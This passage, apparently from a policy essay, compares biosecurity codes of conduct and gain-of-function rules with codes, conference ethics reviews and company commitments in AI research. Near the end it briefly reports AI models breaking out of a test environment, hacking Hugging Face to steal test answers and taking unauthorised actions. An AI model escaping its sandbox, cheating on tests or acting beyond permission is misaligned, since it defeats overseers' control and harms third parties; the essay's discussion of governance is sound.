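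The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. By then the American board had reversed its advice and supported publication, and Fouchier said he was prepared to submit the paper without a licence, according to Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* He eventually applied under protest. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported in late April that he had the licence, and the paper appeared in June.

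Fouchier's employer went to court over whether a biologist needs the state's permission to publish. In September 2013 the judges sided with the government, which left Fouchier "stunned", according to DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013). An appeal court annulled the ruling in July 2015, but on procedural grounds, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* notes, so the question was never settled. Fouchier had openly considered defying the licence rule but still complied with it.

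### American rules since the dispute

The longest-lasting result of the bird-flu dispute was a series of American funding rules for dual-use research and, increasingly, gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research alters a microbe in ways that may make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts.

| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy for federal agencies | Agencies had to review the work they funded on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins |
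| 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities and other institutions had to review such work too |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Called for extra review before funding work that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Would have merged the two systems of review from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research |
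| July 2026 | Current policy | Bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replaces the four earlier policies |

Between 2014 and 2017, the government also paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses while it developed a policy on such experiments.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the policy but took well over a year.

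The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. Work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund it. They may fund work that only has the potential to meet this definition, but an independent board has to review it first.

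Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for keeping the work out of the forbidden category. If a funded project enters that category, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared free of such risks. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions must also train their researchers every year and keep a record of everyone who accepts the policy.

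Much of this resembles the detailed suggestions that Freeman collected in 2005 and governments left out of their joint statement. Two decades later, one of those governments has written many of the same duties into the terms of its grants, with penalties for violations.

But the wording is vague, as it is in many codes. A surge in hospital admissions or the release of dangerous information could count as a "significant negative" consequence. Research has "potential" to produce an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Careful virologists could easily disagree about whether an experiment qualifies, and one who judges wrongly might lose five years of funding.

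Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes critics of the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The report also says that agencies suspended 40 projects under the order in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology, whose representative had preferred self-regulation in 2002, warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

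The order has changed practice in 40 laboratories or groups of laboratories, more than anyone has documented for a biosecurity code. That does not show whether it has made anyone safer, because a funder can use its power as effectively against useful experiments that someone has misclassified as against dangerous ones.

The ban does not yet cover privately funded research, although institutions that take federal money must report such work if it falls into either category. It also exempts purely computational research unless a foreign organisation on the government's list of concern takes part. Agencies were due to publish detailed guidance in November 2026. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that suspended projects stay suspended until the guidance and the new review system are in place.

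NIH also plans to replace the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease, not just recombinant or synthetic DNA. The new policy would still be a condition of funding.

### He Jiankui and the edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV. Their children could inherit the changes, and many scientific and ethical bodies had said that nobody should make heritable edits yet. UN News (2015), for example, reported the view of UNESCO's bioethics committee that doctors should edit human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and "without enacting modifications for descendants". Chinese health ministry rules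 from 2003 also forbade such edits, but they were not criminal law.

He knew about the norms. In the same week as his announcement, a scientific journal published ethical principles that he and his colleagues had written for gene editing in embryos. The journal later retracted the article. This case is awkward for the view that people absorb a code by writing one, since he had already done what most of his profession thought unethical. He may have convinced himself that his principles permitted it, or written them as a defence.

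Several American scientists had heard about his plans in advance, and at least one had urged him not to go ahead, but none raised a public alarm. They had no obvious office to report to, nor a clear duty to do so, so there was no way to apply a norm shared by nearly everyone in the field to the one person about to break it. A code with a named contact point, like the one in Freeman's paper, might have helped, though only if the contact had some authority in China.

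A court in Shenzhen found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged the ethical approval that a review board was supposed to give as a safeguard. In December 2019 it convicted them of practising medicine illegally and sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China then amended its criminal code to specifically cover implanting edited embryos, with effect from March 2021.

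*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, published in *Nature* in March 2019, called for a global moratorium on all clinical uses. Paul Berg signed it, 45 years after his first letter calling for a moratorium. The norm against heritable editing had not stopped He Jiankui, but it may have stopped others, since many fertility clinics and laboratories could have attempted the same thing and hardly any are known to have tried. They may also have held back because they feared lawsuits, prosecution or the loss of a licence, and a single notorious case cannot show how much each reason mattered.

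### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so the companies can notice when someone orders part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group, and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare each order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and check who the customer is.

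The protocol is a code of conduct for suppliers, so only the company's staff and software have to follow it. Customers do not need to have heard of it, agree with it or recognise any risk, which avoids the problem that caused many codes for scientists to fail.

The consortium has said that its members represent about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That is the industry's own figure, and it measures how much DNA the members could make, not the share of risky orders that are screened. A person with bad intentions would presumably look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent. Screening also costs money, so companies that skip it can charge less. As with norms on publishing dangerous methods, nearly everyone has to comply before the norm gives much protection.

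Membership does not guarantee that screening works either. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The companies could fairly reply that the customer was a genuine biosecurity organisation. The test was still more informative than signatures on the protocol, because it measured what the companies did.

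American governments have tried to penalize suppliers that don't screen their orders by depriving them of customers. In 2024 the White House science office drew up a framework requiring federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. The May 2025 executive order then required the office to revise or replace it. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on screening. It would go further than a condition on grants because a law can also bind companies whose customers receive no public money.

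### The call not to build mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to attack it. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes their conclusion that, unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, mirror organisms "should not be created".

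The signatories included people who had been working to create mirror bacteria. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating them had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement at a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. As in 1974, the norm was against a specific kind of work and came from the people best placed to do it.

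*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the American National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and that European and Chinese funders had supported related work. By February 2026, however, several American funders had said that they would not pay for research aimed at mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but the major scientific bodies had not declared one. Britain's public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

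The American policy of July 2026 went further by listing the creation of mirror organisms as an example of dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may no longer fund it. The scientists' appeal had become a condition of federal funding nineteen months after the warning, about as quickly as the 1974 letter led to the NIH guidelines. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against the research.

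Mirror life is probably the clearest recent example of scientists changing their plans because of a norm, since some of them have said publicly what they used to want and why they stopped. But they gave up little, because the goal was still distant. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the creation of mirror life ten to thirty years away. Some of the old projects may also have been winding down anyway, and the evidence that all such work has stopped is limited to scientists saying they know of no one still pursuing it.

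Scientists disagree much more about the steps towards a mirror organism. Mirror-image proteins could be used in longer-lasting medicines, and the signatories want that work to continue. There is less agreement about a mirror ribosome, the structure that would let a cell build such proteins itself. The WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should make one. In Ireland's article, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady also opposes making one, but says others would argue that it could simplify the manufacture of mirror molecules, which could happen outside living cells. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, is among those who think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

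The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed an international code of conduct in which scientists and funders would promise not to create mirror bacteria, as a step towards stronger government action. Most of the people concerned would probably sign it, since they already agree. A code that also restricted work on mirror ribosomes would mean giving up research that might be useful, so its drafters would have to choose between a clear rule and many signatures.

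## Codes for AI researchers: what exists and what has been measured

An AI researcher can come under several codes at once. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code of professional duties for its members, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has one for authors who submit papers. Her employer may also have made safety promises to the White House, but these apply only to the company. These are all rules for people and organisations, unlike the documents that AI companies write to tell their models how to behave.

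Researchers have measured more in AI than in biology because AI conferences put their papers and many of their reviews online. Most of the evidence comes from these conferences.

### The main texts

| Text | Type | Whom it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Aspirational | Researchers, laboratories, funders and governments | None |
| ACM code of ethics (2018) | Advisory, with some enforcement | Individual computing professionals | Possible loss of membership |
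| White House commitments (2023) | Aspirational, with some advice | Companies | None |
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics (2023) | Advisory, with some enforcement | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Possible rejection of a paper |
| Protein-design commitments (2024) | Advisory | Senior scientists who sign | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Enforceable through the law behind it | Companies | Fines under the EU's AI Act |

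The Asilomar AI Principles were drawn up at a conference held at the Californian venue where molecular biologists had met in 1975. One of the 23 principles is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI laboratories agreed to the principles, as did researchers who doubt that AI threatens human existence. Some leading researchers supported a later letter calling for a pause in AI development, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to do so. Company leaders did support a statement on AI risk that called for no restrictions. People seem less willing to sign documents that set clear restrictions, and the same might be true of a code on mirror life.

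The ACM code is more specific. It obliges computing professionals to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and to consider going outside their organisation if its leaders do nothing. It also calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. McNamara and colleagues found no effect of this code on developers' choices, though their groups were small. The ACM can expel members, but programmers don't need to be members to find work.

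NeurIPS has more power over its authors because publishing a paper there can establish a researcher's career. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji argue in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* that practical improvements, such as better documentation and more careful release of models and data, can often reduce harm. In the code, NeurIPS asks authors to pay research participants fairly, to seek consent when they build a dataset from real people's data, and to consider foreseeable uses that could injure or kill. It reserves the right to reject papers that violate the code.

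Most of the code tells authors what they should consider or communicate. One of its few outright bans is on research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". The ban has the same weakness as the Australian microbiologists' item 12, because it depends on the purpose of the research. A paper on recognising people from drones could pass if its authors said it was for mountain rescue.

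Newer conference codes borrow heavily from older ones. ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, drafted its *Ethics* in February 2026, taking inspiration from another conference's code, which drew on texts descended from the ACM's. As with international templates in biology, borrowing saves work, but drafters miss some of the useful arguments involved in writing a code from scratch.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the duties it explains are legally binding. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that refuses must do so another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The law allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's power to impose them was due to begin only in August 2026, so it is too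 early to judge the effect of the fines.

### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors of very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply to them.

The conference was unclear about the consequences of a poor statement. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the conference ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement on one official page, but warned on another that it might reject papers for ethical reasons. The rules are compatible, since a reviewer can object to an experiment without objecting to the statement about it, but authors could easily have been confused.

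Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the conference sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets. Removing a dataset changes the research itself, so the review probably had some effect on practice, but only for very few of the more than 9,000 submissions.

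For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Researchers effectively opted out in about 10 per cent of papers. The rate was 25 per cent for theoretical papers and 2 per cent for applied ones. This difference is sensible, since the social effects of a theorem are much harder to foresee than those of a medical tool.

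Length is a poor measure of how much thought went into a statement, so Ashurst and colleagues also counted certain words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy. A sentence about helping hospitals, for example, can be entirely positive without using any of the listed words.

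Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. The most common subject was efficiency, which 30 per cent mentioned, followed by bias (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent). Authors often treated efficiency as a benefit without explaining who would gain from it. Some left out negative consequences, and one team said its work had none. Others described the benefits at length and added a brief caveat at the end, for example that the military might use any method of this kind.

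Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority spent less than two hours on their broader impact statements, and just under half spent less than one. But 16 per cent asked someone else for help, and some of those who supported the requirement valued the thinking it made them do.

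The statements show that a conference with power over publication can get nearly every author to write something, but not that anyone changed an experiment. Authors had little opportunity to make changes, because most would have finished the research before they wrote their statements.

### The checklist

In 2021 the conference replaced the mandatory statement with a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact, because authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative impacts. They could answer no without having their paper rejected for it.

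Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 32.9 per cent. About 90 per cent of papers had included some kind of statement the year before.

The comparison is not exact, because Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt, whereas the 2021 search could miss a discussion that used different words. Liu and colleagues checked for this by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match, and found no missed discussions. That sample is small. If 22 per cent of the 1,566 had contained a missed discussion, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of finding none in 12 papers. Even at that rate, the share of 2021 papers with a discussion would have been just under half,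 well below 90 per cent.

Many authors stopped writing statements as soon as they could, which suggests that the first year had not created much of a habit. Those who continued were presumably more interested in the subject or had more to discuss, so their statements should have been better than average. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 and found that 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce a harm and 2 per cent (five papers) carried one out. One of the five had developed a method of calculation that needs less computation, to limit the environmental impact of training.

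Authors more often described the risks as outside their control. They wrote that malicious users might misuse the work, that practitioners should take care, or that the whole subfield had the same problems. Some of this is fair, since someone who improves a general method for sorting data cannot oversee everyone who uses it. But the guidelines asked authors to discuss how to reduce harms, and most did not.

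### Ethics reviewers at the conferences

The 2021 reforms also gave ethics reviewers a larger role. Liu and colleagues analysed all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. About two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, usually more discussion or documentation. Six per cent recommended removing something, such as a controversial dataset or an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. When authors replied, they always accepted at least some of the suggestions. The analysis excludes another 215 papers with ethics reviews because the conference rejected them and their reviews stayed private, so the most serious cases may be missing.

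NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 474 of 10,858 papers in 2022 (4.4 per cent) and 502 of 13,321 in 2023 (3.8 per cent). In the datasets and benchmarks track, the rate fell from 25 to 11 per cent. The ethics chairs took these trends as a sign that the research community was taking ethics more seriously.

That may be right, but reviewers could also have become less willing to flag papers. The form also changed. From 2023 reviewers had to choose at least one category when they flagged a paper, whereas in 2022, 80 of the 362 flagged papers in the main track had no category. This change probably explains some of the rise in particular concerns, such as the jump from 47 to 122 papers flagged for discrimination, bias or fairness. In 2023 reviewers flagged only 76 papers for inappropriate applications and impact, the category closest to misuse in biology.

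NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the main track's 2023 rate, reviewers would flag about 690 of the 2025 submissions. If each flagged paper received two ethics reviews and each ethics reviewer took five papers, the conference would need about 280 ethics reviewers. It recruited 396 in 2023, so it should be able to find enough people, though finding enough who know the relevant field may be harder.

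The penalty for ignoring these codes remains weak. NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". Ethics reviewers advise the programme committee, which alone decides whether to accept a paper. The committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In the past, authors whose papers were rejected for this reason received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

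### What authors did after a flag

The best evidence on whether such reviews change research comes from another large conference, ICLR, which publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, along with their reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,498 submissions that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

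Of these papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions and confirmed 446 by reading each one alongside the original. They then compared the two versions on the part of the research that the reviewer had objected to.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
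| Mainly the wording or discussion | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

The authors left the methods and procedures in question unchanged in 83 per cent of cases. In the remaining 76 papers, they made changes such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests or restricting access to data.

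The study had no comparison group of similar papers without a flag, and authors change their methods between submissions for many reasons, so the 17 per cent who changed something does not measure the flags' effect. The effect could also be larger than it appears, because a team that abandoned a project after a flag would not show up among the resubmissions. The study also left out the roughly 640 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, for which the conference could have made publication conditional on changes.

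A flag can also be mistaken. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Of 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues examined closely, six involved practices that the authors had followed before the flag. Leaving the research alone may have been right in some of the 370 unchanged cases.

Still, the review histories show that reviewers' influence depended heavily on their power over the decision. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. The next conference's reviewers might not notice the problem, and nobody would tell them that earlier reviewers had flagged it. In interviews, one author described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared them to a coin flip. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, so these views may not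 be typical.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences introduce an ethics review before the main experiments. The second proposal resembles the medical editors' rule on registering trials, but it would be harder to apply in machine learning, where a team can start a project and have results within a week.

### The protein designers' pledge

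Scientists who use AI to design proteins have made the pledge that comes closest to the biosecurity codes. It came out of a meeting at the University of Washington in October 2023. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) reports that the first signatories included more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries, who promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm". The number of signatories later passed 170, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

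Some of the commitments are much more specific than that promise. Signatories must report worrying research practices, which the Tianjin guidelines do not require, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The Decoder quotes the signatories as saying that a protein designed on a computer can do no harm until someone makes it, so the purchase of DNA is a natural point for a check. But the test with disguised flu fragments showed that a laboratory could keep this commitment and still buy from a company whose screening is poor.

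Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the signatories kept the pledge. The commitment on buying DNA would be fairly easy to study by comparing a laboratory's suppliers before and after it signed. Many signatories may already have been buying from companies that screen orders, since these companies have most of the market, so compliance could be nearly perfect even if the pledge had almost no effect.

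The signatories promised to review the commitments regularly, and the group remained active after publishing them. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* describes the actions that a January 2025 workshop recommended for scientists, policymakers and funders. GeekWire noted that researchers from Google DeepMind, a leader in the field, were not among the early signatories, though Google had its own AI commitments. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) mentions that several senior members of the company had signed as individuals, which can help a company's reputation somewhat without committing the company itself to anything.

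### Company promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting models from theft and reporting what models can and cannot do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Their results concern promises signed by companies rather than codes for researchers, but no comparable study of AI researchers' own pledges seems to exist.

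Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for example whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if they found sufficient evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, then the whole team discussed disagreements.

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the combinations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would agree on 50 per cent. A standard correction for chance gives

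$$\frac{0.756 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.51,$$

so the scorers got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The main source of disagreement was the wording of the commitments. It is hard to decide, for instance, whether a company has "empowered" its trust and safety team.

Scores averaged 53.3 per cent, ranging from 13.3 per cent for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, to 83.3 per cent for OpenAI. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

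Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of 48, or about 17 per cent.

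A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A firm may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof. The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either.

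The study cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect like the one among companies with ethics codes. They recommend that future commitments be specific, suit the company's role and include a way for the public to verify them.

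Governments and companies still favour voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new set of commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Researchers could score the companies now, to provide the baseline that the 2023 commitments lacked, and score them again in a year.

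Companies also write their own safety policies and decide whether they have broken them, which is a conflict of interest. Some of these policies set a threshold at which the company promises to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. By the end of the month OpenAI had not confirmed that the threshold was crossed, though it had deactivated the more capable model and restricted access to it.

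### Letters from staff

AI companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled people, who can put pressure on their employers by acting together. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused, and their staff urged them to resist. The letter is close to Luegenbiehl and Davis's idea of a code as a contract between professionals, under which anyone brought in to replace a professional who refused would refuse too.

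A larger letter followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading companies asked the American government to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They worried that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that progress would outrun people's ability to control it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

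Signing the letter commits nobody to do anything, so it is not a code of conduct. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but Nolan quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of them as saying "they don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Lichtenberg's advertisers had the same problem, and she thought a shared code could solve it. The signatories evidently thought that AI companies would need governments as well as a code.

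OpenAI soon endorsed the letter's aim, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. The magazine attributed this partly to the letter. But the incidents were reason enough to pause, and both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models, so it is hard to credit the letter with much of the change.

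The international tools the letter asked for do not yet exist. Leicht (2026) argued in November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that "no one knows" what pacing means or how it would work. This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures from rival companies, as vagueness has helped many codes.

That October, a Fordham University law professor called for a "Hippocratic" code that would give individual AI developers duties and help them resist pressure for profit (Gosier, 2026, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*). A week later, about 400 researchers called for an outside international body that would have power over AI systems and enforce safety standards (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*).

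### Protection for people who report risks

A copy of the July letter's signatory list from the first evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter withheld their names, even though the letter was cautious and one company's chief executive had signed it. Some may just have valued their privacy, but reporting a specific danger at one's own company would be much riskier than signing the letter.

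In a 2024 letter quoted by The Hill, AI company staff argued that ordinary whistle-blower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A biologist who reports a lawful but alarming experiment has the same difficulty. The staff asked companies to support open criticism and not to make agreements that stop people from criticising a company over risks. Some also feared retaliation.

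California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The Act provides the kind of protection that Freeman's 2005 paper envisaged and adds enforcement by a court.

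The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on more general laws. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to journalists. A risk also counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee may well be unsure whether a worrying test result meets that threshold, although the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that it does.

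Support for state laws of this kind has grown with the incidents. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three such laws called recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI had traced it to its own test, so the case did not depend on a whistle-blower. Reports from staff are more likely to matter when a model does something dangerous inside the company and no outsider notices. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year on the reports employees make under the law.

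## What carries over from biology to AI research, and what does not

Several specialists have proposed extending biology's codes and rules to AI. This analogy could fail because the measures never worked in biology, or because AI research lacks whatever made them work there. The first risk is considerable, because there is so little evidence that biosecurity codes changed what biologists do.

### Proposals that borrow from biology

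The proposal closest to the biosecurity codes came from a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) warned that people could also use such software to design poisons. The company had not considered this until a Swiss arms-control conference invited it to speak about misuse. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) quotes the company's researchers as saying they had been vaguely aware of worries about germs and toxic chemicals, "but that did not relate to us", because they worked mainly on computers. Rappert and Dando had found much the same attitude in British biology departments.

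The researchers wanted companies to adopt a code of conduct committing them to train employees, secure their technology and prevent misuse. They pointed to the Hague guidelines for chemists, according to Reasons to Believe, a Christian organisation that writes about science. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists their other suggestions, which included ethics training for computing students, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and impact statements in applications to funders. Scientists would write those statements before the research, when they can still change it, unlike the ones NeurIPS required in 2020. The researchers' experience is better evidence for education than for codes, because they changed their minds after somebody asked them to think about misuse.

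In January 2026 the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson proposed a more modest extension. A draft before the BWC working group encouraged voluntary codes and welcomed the Tianjin guidelines, which Nelson considered excellent but too focused on laboratory scientists. According to *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Nelson wanted the draft to mention "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology" as well. Countries would then encourage their AI companies to adopt similar codes for training and releasing models that work with biological data.

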